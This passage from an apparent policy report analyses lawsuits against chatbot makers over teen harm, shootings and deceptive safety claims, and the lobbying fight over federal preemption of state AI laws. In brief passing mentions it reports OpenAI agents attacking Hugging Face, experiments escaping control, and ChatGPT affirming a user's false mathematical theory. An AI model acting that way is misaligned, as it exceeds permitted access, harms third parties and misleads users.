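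FIRE has a point, because people use chatbots to get ideas and information, and their interest in receiving them does not obviously depend on who or what wrote the words. But a ruling that the output is speech would not defeat every claim, because a company can, for example, check a user's age without censoring any message. In one of the Florida State University cases, the widow of a man killed in the shooting argues that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

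### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what other people post on them. It does not protect content that the company helped to create, and OpenAI's model writes ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI could reply that the model works from a user's prompt and from text that other people wrote. This argument would be more persuasive when ChatGPT reproduces a passage from somebody's web page than when it composes a new diet plan for a teenager.

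Character.AI's custom characters are a closer case, because users supply each character's name, description and definition. Garcia alleged, however, that they depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. The defendants in her case relied mainly on free speech and the argument that the app was not a product. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2024) noted that whether the law covers generative AI was undecided, and none of the chatbot rulings in the table settled the question.

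Social-media companies have a better claim to this protection because their users write the posts, but they have still struggled to avoid trial with it. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees a large group of cases in Los Angeles, allowed a negligence claim to proceed in October 2023. In *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024), she explained that Section 230 did not bar several of the families' theories, although some of their allegations could be read as attacking the companies for publishing other people's posts.

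In November 2025 Kuhl rejected the defence again and sent three cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*). She wrote in a *Minute Order* on K.G.M.'s case that Meta "essentially re-litigates questions" she had already decided. These are a trial judge's rulings, and a higher court could disagree.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

A person injured by a defective product can often recover damages without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Companies therefore have a reason to call their chatbots services. In a motion quoted in the presentation *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), Character Technologies argued that product-liability law covers neither services nor "intangible content and ideas". OpenAI similarly argues that ChatGPT is not a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, a Law360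 report on three of the Florida State University suits.

Judge Conway ruled that Garcia could bring product claims over the app's design, but not over the ideas in its conversations. She allowed claims over the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Conway cited a Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit someone, allegedly because the company's app had distracted the driver. The injured person's claim likewise concerned the app's design, not any opinion it expressed.

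Courts in the social-media cases have split on whether platforms are products. Judge Kuhl held that they were not but let the families sue for negligence, while a federal judge in California allowed product claims over particular features. A company that convinces a court that its platform is not a product may therefore defeat one claim without ending the case.

The line between design and ideas will matter for Florida's defective-design count against OpenAI. An age check is clearly a design feature, but a rule that ends a conversation when a user describes a suicide plan is harder to classify because it responds to what the user says. A county judge does not have to follow a federal trial judge's reading of Florida law, but may find Garcia useful because few courts have considered the question.

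### Suicide and crimes by users

OpenAI also argues that it is not responsible for what users do. Someone who sues for negligence must show that the company owed a duty of care and caused the harm by failing to meet it. Another person's deliberate crime often breaks the chain of causation, but not if the company should have guarded against that kind of harm.

In one of the Florida State University cases, OpenAI argued that it could not have known about the attack in advance and was not obliged to alert anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In its later motion in three cases, it said it was not liable for the criminal use of factual information. This defence is good when a user asks something like when the student union is busiest, which many students could have answered innocently, but much weaker if the user has also asked how many victims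 would bring notoriety.

The ruling in Garcia gives the victims' claims some support. Garcia's son was not in the company's custody, which is the usual basis for a duty to prevent a suicide. But Judge Conway held that Character Technologies had plausibly created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and was in a position to control that risk. That was enough to allege a duty, though Garcia would still have had to prove the facts. The shooting cases would extend that duty to the harm of people who were not using the chatbot.

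In June 2025, OpenAI banned the account of a user who had repeatedly described gun violence. Employees discussed calling the police but decided against it. The user was using ChatGPT again that autumn, and in February 2026 killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. These details come from IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news report on OpenAI's motion to dismiss the victims' suits.

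OpenAI denies that it has the special duty of a psychotherapist, who may have to warn others when a patient threatens a specific person. It has a serious argument, because many people who write about violence are writing fiction or venting anger, and a broad duty to report them would expose private conversations to the police. But the employees' discussion makes it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

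OpenAI also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and suggested professional help more than 500 times. These responses suggest that the safeguards often worked, but each refusal also means that OpenAI's system had detected a problem with this user.

OpenAI has made a similar argument about Adam Raine, the 16-year-old whose suicide Florida describes in its complaint. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it. That history is relevant to causation, but ChatGPT could still have made him worse. A jury would need to see what else ChatGPT said to him.

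Raine's case is one of twelve that the order *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought from several California counties before a single court in San Francisco. The original motion covered eight cases, five of them over deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* says that the court found common questions of law and fact, which is a reason to manage the cases together but not a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong. Bernard and Hendrix report that the group behind many of the suits filed four more in October and expects them to join the consolidated cases.

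Two other early defeats for OpenAI were also narrow. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself, reasoning that the related state cases would not resolve all of the suit's claims. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge kept a man's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs. OpenAI had already suspended the account, and the judge did not decide whether the company was liable.

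### Why deception claims avoid many of these defences

A state that sues over OpenAI's advertising is challenging the company's own statements. The First Amendment does not protect false advertising, and Section 230 does not cover what a company says about itself. Consumer-protection statutes generally apply to services as well as products. Causation is also less of an obstacle, because a state seeking penalties usually does not have to prove that anyone was harmed. Garcia sued under the same Florida statute as the attorney general, but as a private plaintiff she had to show that the deception caused actual damage.

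The defences matter more when a state relies on what the chatbot told a user. Florida, for example, cites ChatGPT's assurances to Allan Brooks that his mathematical theory was real. The Garcia ruling also helps the state here. Judge Conway allowed a deception claim over characters that insisted they were real people, because the company had allegedly developed, distributed and promoted them. But she noted that the plaintiff had never specifically alleged that her son believed a therapist character held a licence, and a chatbot's false statement was not enough unless it misled someone.

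Disclaimers could also help OpenAI. Mark Walters, a radio host, sued the company for defamation after ChatGPT generated a false statement for a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court dismissed the claim, partly because OpenAI warned users that answers could be inaccurate and partly because the journalist admitted that he had not believed this one, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025). In a consumer-protection case, however, one sceptical journalist's reaction is weak evidence of what a reasonable teenager or parent would believe after reading an advertisement that promises safety.

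### Three safety statements, from most to least specific

OpenAI can still argue that a safety statement was puffery, an honest opinion or a prediction that turned out to be wrong. These defences are generally stronger for vaguer statements.

| Statement | Evidence that could prove it misleading | OpenAI's best answer |
|---|---|---|
| The app's 12+ age rating, challenged by eight states | OpenAI's answers to the app store, compared with what ChatGPT produced | Its answers were accurate and the store chose the category |
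| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", challenged by Florida | Records showing which teenagers received the protections when OpenAI published the post | "Helps" promises some protection, not complete safety |
| Safety is "core to our mission", challenged by Florida | Records showing that OpenAI's leaders did not mean it | It is a statement of values that nobody can measure |

The age rating is probably the states' best target of the three, because it seems to conflict with OpenAI's position that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over. A 12+ rating would have indicated to parents that the app was suitable for 12-year-olds, whom OpenAI said should not be using it. However, the store may not have offered a closer category at the time, and a one-year gap is small compared with what the states say ChatGPT did to teenagers.

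In the second statement, "by default" is a factual claim that investigators can check, because it describes a setting that applies without anyone turning it on. "Safe" is vaguer, and "helps" weakens it further. If OpenAI automatically gave some teenagers a more restricted version, it could argue that the sentence was literally true. Florida would then have to show that an ordinary parent would have understood it to cover teenagers who had given a false age or none.

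The company could easily defend the third statement as puffery or opinion. Florida's best response is that even an opinion can mislead people if the speaker leaves out facts that undermine it. Jan Leike's warning to the board that safety was coming third is evidence of such facts, but it shows what one senior employee thought of the company's priorities, not that Altman was lying about his own. Because this statement is the vaguest of the three, the state would need the most revealing internal documents to prove it was deceptive.

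A prediction such as "our next model will be safer" raises the same problem of proof, because the state would have to show that OpenAI did not believe it or had no reasonable basis for it.

### How public-nuisance suits end

Florida's and California's public-nuisance claims do not require proof of a false statement, but courts disagree about how far such claims can go. In 2019 an Oklahoma judge ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million over its opioid painkillers. Two years later the state's supreme court overturned the judgment, holding that nuisance law did not cover making, marketing and selling the drugs. By contrast, New Mexico won a $567 million order against Meta in August 2026 to repair a public nuisance, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

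The Oklahoma court's reasoning would help OpenAI more in Florida than in California, because Florida objects to a lawful product that OpenAI offers to consumers. California's claim is about experiments that escaped OpenAI's control and reached other people's computers, which looks more like a traditional nuisance, such as pollution leaking from a factory.

Many large cases settle before higher courts can resolve these disagreements. Forty-six states settled with the major tobacco companies in 1998, and opioid companies agreed to pay tens of billions of dollars despite the Oklahoma ruling. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) describes the coordinated ChatGPT cases as a step towards litigation on that scale. Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) reports that Meta settled the first school-district case over social media in May 2026, less than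 four weeks before trial and after YouTube, Snap and TikTok had settled.

Meta's settlement with the states followed in August. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey had been trying their case in Oakland for less than ten days (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). The main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, and Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion (JURIST, *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*, 2026).

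Under the main agreement, Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years. It will pay another $5 billion if other major social-media companies accept comparable protections for young people, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion*. Agreeing to pay more if competitors accept these protections makes sense if Meta was worried about losing teenagers to less restricted apps. OpenAI could want similar terms, since it has already asked the states for rules that cover the whole industry.

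The settlement also makes Meta's promises enforceable in court, unlike any of the voluntary commitments to the White House. *Unpacking Meta’s Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) describes it as a compromise in which neither side got everything it wanted. New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, objected that the deal left out child protections his state had already won at trial (Gioino, 2026, *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections*). States that refuse to settle with OpenAI might also win stronger protections, but they would risk losing on a defence that no higher court has yet tested in a chatbot case.

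## Lobbying over who may regulate AI

Congress could settle some of the questions in the state cases before any higher court does, because federal law can preempt, or displace, state law. Several AI companies that publicly asked for regulation have also asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. Whether such a federal law would end the suits depends on its wording, since the attorneys general rely mainly on consumer-protection statutes that apply to every kind of business.

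### Public positions and later requests

On 16 May 2023, Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency license the most capable AI models and withdraw licences from developers that broke safety standards. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that rules for the most advanced models should be federal. This was compatible with Altman's proposal, which was also for federal regulation. Governor Newsom later vetoed the bill.

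The main change came in March 2025, when OpenAI sent the Trump administration its proposals for a national AI plan. It suggested that companies voluntarily cooperate with the federal government in return for relief from the hundreds of AI bills before state legislatures. In May, Altman told another Senate committee that it would be "disastrous" to require government approval before the release of a powerful model, although the licensing OpenAI had asked for in 2023 was a form of approval. He may have changed his mind sincerely, since Chinese competition had become much stronger. But the 2023 request had carried little risk for OpenAI, because no bill to create a licensing agency was close to passing.

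| Company | Public position | Later request or action |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | License powerful models (May 2023) | Preempt state laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation (March 2025) |
| Google | AI is "too important not to regulate" (May 2023) | Preempt state laws on the most advanced models (March 2025) |
| Meta | Government is "ultimately responsible" for balancing innovation and safeguards (September 2023) | Sets up political committees to oppose state AI rules (August and September 2025) |
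| Andreessen Horowitz | Large AI companies must not win a government-protected cartel (June 2023) | Funds a political committee that wants one national framework (August 2025) |
| xAI | Its owner, Elon Musk, says California should probably pass SB 1047 (August 2024) | Sues over AI laws in Colorado and Minnesota (2026) |
| Anthropic | Governments should be able to block dangerous models (June 2026) | Proposes that the government must first persuade a court (October 2026) |

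Google's two statements are compatible, because a company can want regulation and want it to be federal. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, has been the most consistent of the six. It opposed strict AI rules in 2023 and still does.

Anthropic's record has been more mixed. In July 2024 it asked California to weaken SB 1047, partly by removing penalties that could apply before a model had caused any harm. In August it wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In June 2025 Dario Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws as too blunt.

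Companies lobby the states as well as Congress. Tokmakov (2026) writes in *The State AI Law War* that by July 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were both pushing hard for state AI laws, but for opposite kinds.

### The moratorium the Senate rejected

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulation for ten years. Forty attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to oppose it. Kelley Drye's *Bipartisan Coalition of State AGs Oppose Federal Effort* (2025) predicted that they would use state laws against unfair and deceptive practices whatever Congress decided.

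State attorneys general probably could still have sued AI companies under general consumer protection laws if the moratorium had passed. It exempted requirements that treated AI like comparable technology, and R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* concluded that a general law against deception could still apply. Senator Maria Cantwell, however, published a memorandum warning of the moratorium's effect on state consumer protection. *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation* (Haykel, 2025) included consumer protection among five areas of state law that the moratorium might affect, but it analyzed statutes that states had written for AI, which were in much more danger than general ones.

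A late Senate compromise would have shortened the ban to five years. It would have exempted laws against unfair or deceptive practices, but only if they did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That condition would have given companies a new defence. A developer facing a billion-dollar penalty could have argued that the penalty itself was a disproportionate burden, and a judge would have had to rule on that before deciding whether the company had misled anyone.

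The compromise collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. *State AI Laws Survive the One Big Beautiful Bill* (Copeland and Krawiec, 2025) reports that members of both parties objected that nobody could foresee AI's abilities over ten years and that the bill offered no federal rules to replace the state ones. The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption itself, because even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it. Republicans tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed.

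### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump then acted without a vote in Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December 2025 that the White House published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so Trump told federal agencies to put pressure on the states. The attorney general was to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws within 90 days, and states with laws on the list would lose access to some federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.

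Trump's instruction to the Federal Trade Commission matters most for the suits against AI companies. He told the agency to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require a model to alter "truthful outputs". The theory is that a company would deceive its users if a state made its model give them something other than the truth.

A suit over a false advertisement does not raise this problem, because it concerns the company's own words. An order about what a chatbot may say is more likely to raise it. If a teenager asks ChatGPT how much of a drug is lethal, an accurate answer is a truthful output, and OpenAI could argue that a state may not make it give a different one. The state could reply that refusing to answer deceives nobody, and that an agency's policy statement does not bind a court.

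Trump also told his advisers not to propose preempting child-safety laws. But that exception covers only the legislation he asked them to draft, not the task force's lawsuits.

A harsher leaked draft of the order attacked California's SB 53 by name and blamed such laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. The signed order omits both passages and singles out only one state law, Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", meaning AI decisions that disadvantage protected groups.

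The Justice Department set up the task force and in April 2026 joined xAI's suit against the Colorado law. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* explains that the state agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request for an injunction. Colorado then replaced the law with a milder one. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reports that a federal proposal in July still cited the repealed law.

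xAI also challenged a Minnesota law, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, against software that makes realistic nude images of people. The Justice Department supported xAI there too, according to Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*. In September a federal judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after its passage to sue. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI has appealed.

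Both cases concern laws that states wrote for AI, not general consumer-protection statutes, which would be much harder to portray as attacks on the AI industry.

### Preemption in the drafts of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would set federal safety rules and preempt state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced a version in July as the FRONTIER Act. A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

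The June draft would have preempted state AI laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not "generally applicable" ones. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, found little agreement on what this exception means. The exception plainly does not cover SB 53, which applies only to AI developers. Tennessee's ELVIS Act is harder to classify because it bans copying an artist's voice with any technology, but legislators passed it in response to AI. Consumer-protection statutes are among the safest from preemption because they do not single out AI.

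The orders that states seek under those statutes are less safe from federal preemption. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects courts to consider a state rule's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling meat from animals that could not walk, because the ban in effect regulated slaughterhouse operations, which federal law barred states from doing. OpenAI could make a similar argument about Florida's request that the company stop developing models without independent guardrails. Florida would answer that it was enforcing a general statute, and the draft did not clearly settle which argument should win.

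Preemption could also weaken a general statute indirectly. If Congress preempted SB 53, California could no longer treat a violation of it as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law, though the state could still sue over deception.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Suit over a false advertisement | Order to stop or change a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, 2025 | Most AI-specific rules, for ten years | Probably survives | At risk if it treats AI differently from comparable technology |
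| Trump's order, December 2025 | None by itself | Survives | Open to challenge if it changes truthful answers |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Rules on developing models, for three years | Survives | At risk if it controls training or testing |
| Anthropic's draft, October 2026 | Disclosure, evaluation and incident-reporting rules | Probably survives | Barred if it suspends a model over catastrophic risk |
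| Three bills, December 2026 | None that are stronger | Survives | Survives |

Congress could remove most of this doubt by naming consumer-protection statutes in an unconditional exception. This approach has precedents in two federal privacy proposals, which would have preempted some state privacy laws while preserving others that protected consumers and civil rights, according to the Center for American Progress (2025).

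The last row shows how far the debate has moved. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills that were before Congress or in draft on 4 December: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. Supporters of preemption could still demand it in exchange for their votes.

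### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

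The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. It would have to weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Encode's Nathan Calvin objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

A hypothetical case shows why the omission matters. Suppose blocking a model for a month would cost its developer and users $200 million, while leaving it available would carry a 5% chance of a $10 billion disaster. Blocking is the better choice, because the expected loss from the disaster is $500 million. But the $200 million loss is nearly certain, and a judge might not regard a 5% chance of disaster as imminent. The judge would presumably still consider the danger, since Commerce has to prove it, but the draft spells out only the arguments for keeping the model available.

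Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared Anthropic's draft bill with the version of the FRONTIER Act then before Congress. The FRONTIER Act would have required evaluators to have a licence, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves and be paid by the developer, so long as the fee did not depend on the result. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. Hashim considered the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

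Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement quoted at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that any preemption should be "narrow, even scalpel-like", and that the draft let states protect children and whistleblowers and keep their common law on liability. He did not mention consumer-protection statutes. These fall outside the subjects the draft would have preempted, but his assurance about common law does not cover them because they are legislation. Cimino also promised to revise the preemption wording, which he called "not precise enough".

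He argued that the power to block a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. Anthropic had reason to worry, because in June the government had used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 model. In practice this forced the company to withdraw the model from the public, with no chance to contest the decision first. Mowshowitz accepts that officials could abuse this power, but he wants the government to be able to block a model at once and argue about it in court afterwards, because some AI disasters could be irreversible. A short emergency order followed by a prompt hearing would address both concerns better than the draft did.

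EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that Amodei said on 7 December that he had not read the document and that its preemption language was too broad. He said his team had exceeded its task by turning legislative concepts into a complete document, and that Anthropic's position had not changed. His account does not fit easily with Cimino's October description of the draft as a translation of the company's published ideas into legislative language. If Amodei is right, the draft is weaker evidence that he misled the public, but it also shows that his public positions did not control what his lobbyists gave to Congress.

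### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies initially spent little on lobbying. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024, while Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta, an older and larger company with many other interests in Washington, reported spending about $24 million in 2024.

Election spending soon far exceeded the two AI developers' lobbying budgets. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates. It launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funding to elect supporters of a single national framework. Its federal filings for 2025 show $25 million from Andreessen Horowitz and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. The Brockmans gave as individuals, so their donation does not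 establish OpenAI's position, though voters could reasonably wonder how separate it is from the company.

On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was donating $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The group is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, so it could have kept the gift private.

Democrats won control of Congress from January 2027 in the November elections, but this is weak evidence of the effect of AI money because voters had many other reasons to choose a party. Congress's legislative record is a better measure. Leading the Future's backers wanted preemption, but by early December Congress had not passed it, and the leading bills no longer included it. The money may still have helped defeat individual candidates or discouraged others from proposing strict rules. In their newsletter, Hashim and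 colleagues expect AI spending to be far larger in the 2028 presidential election.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI used its court case with Elon Musk to demand documents from at least seven nonprofit groups that had criticised it, including Encode, which had campaigned for SB 53, and The Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, made his subpoena public in October. He said a sheriff's deputy had delivered it to his home during dinner, and that OpenAI was seeking his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

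OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that subpoenas are a normal part of litigation. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's attempt to stop OpenAI's restructuring, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know who was funding the group and whether it was working with Musk. Calvin denied that Musk had funded Encode.

The explanation justifies some of the requests, since a competitor secretly paying for a campaign against OpenAI could have been relevant to the case. It is much harder to see why OpenAI needed a nonprofit's messages about SB 53, which had nothing to do with the restructuring. A small group also has to pay a lawyer to answer even a reasonable subpoena. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". This doesn't prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate its critics, but if it was confident in its explanation, it could have asked only about Musk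 and the groups' funding.

### The case for one national standard

Developers offer the same model in every state because they can't realistically train fifty versions, so the strictest state may in practice set the rules for people who have no vote there. Complying with many sets of rules is also harder for small companies. If each state's rules cost $200,000 a year to follow, fifty sets would cost $10 million, which is half the revenue of a start-up earning $20 million but a negligible expense for OpenAI.

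The federal government also has abilities that states lack. Bullock argues that serious AI risks may soon require complicated regulation, that only the federal government has the staff and national-security authority for it, and that the government needs years to build the expertise. An Illinois law requires audits of AI developers but lets the developers pay their auditors and gives the state no explicit power to write detailed rules, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. A federal agency could license auditors and revoke the licences of those that did poor work. It could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks, whereas California has to accept xAI's bare framework.

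Cimino pointed out that Congress already preempts some state rules on nuclear safety and high-risk medical devices. Few people would want each state to set its own standards for reactor design.

This is a strong argument for federal rules, but a weaker one for stopping states from going further. The main safety laws in California, New York and Illinois have nearly identical transparency requirements, so the patchwork is smaller than one would expect from the number of pending bills. Congress could set a minimum and let states exceed it. Bullock considered the June draft the best federal framework yet but thought it would do more harm than good, because it would have blocked stronger state laws for three years just as the risks were growing.

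The argument is weakest when applied to consumer-protection statutes. Carmakers, banks and toy companies already comply with them in every state, and a company that makes the same truthful claims about its product everywhere has few differences between state laws to reconcile.

### Testing the charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules to serve itself. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (quoted in Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Amodei has acknowledged that people make this accusation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a related worry, asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself when the executive proposing to slow AI down runs the company that is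 winning the race.

Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 is poor evidence for this, because the law does not require smaller developers to publish a framework. A licensing system like the one Altman proposed in 2023 would fit the accusation better, since a start-up might have to wait for a licence while established companies already had theirs.

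Companies can also benefit from rules that require little more than they already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals had failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. This pattern is consistent with regulatory capture, but legislators acting in good faith might also start with practices they know companies can follow.

Preemption allows a third kind of capture, in which a weak federal law protects companies from stronger state ones. Anthropic's draft comes closest to this, because it would have displaced state safety rules without letting Commerce strengthen the federal ones as AI improved. Anthropic might have sincerely feared an abusive government and still written a bill that served its own interests. Andreessen Horowitz likewise may believe that regulation leads to deaths, and it also stands to earn more from its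 investments without regulation.

A company's motives are easier to judge when its beliefs and interests conflict. Anthropic's opposition to the 2025 moratorium is reasonably good evidence of sincerity, because the moratorium would have freed it from state rules and opposing it angered the White House. OpenAI's record is less reassuring. It favoured licensing when no licensing bill was imminent, voluntary cooperation when the new administration disliked regulation, and a tougher SB 53 only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face and California had begun investigating it.

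Internal documents would be better evidence than any of this. A memo estimating how a proposed rule would hurt competitors would support the charge of regulatory capture, while a memo recommending a rule despite its cost to the company would weaken that charge. Attorneys general may struggle to obtain either kind of memo, because the First Amendment protects lobbying and few customers choose a chatbot for its maker's views on preemption. Companies could voluntarily provide some of the evidence by publishing every bill they draft when they send it to a legislator.

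Anthropic has a chance to do that with its revised bill. In his November essay, Amodei called for legislation that would require testing, embed evaluators inside companies and limit how fast AI can improve itself. These rules would constrain Anthropic while it is among the leaders. If the bill includes them and lets states go further, critics will find it harder to argue that the company asks for less in private than in public.
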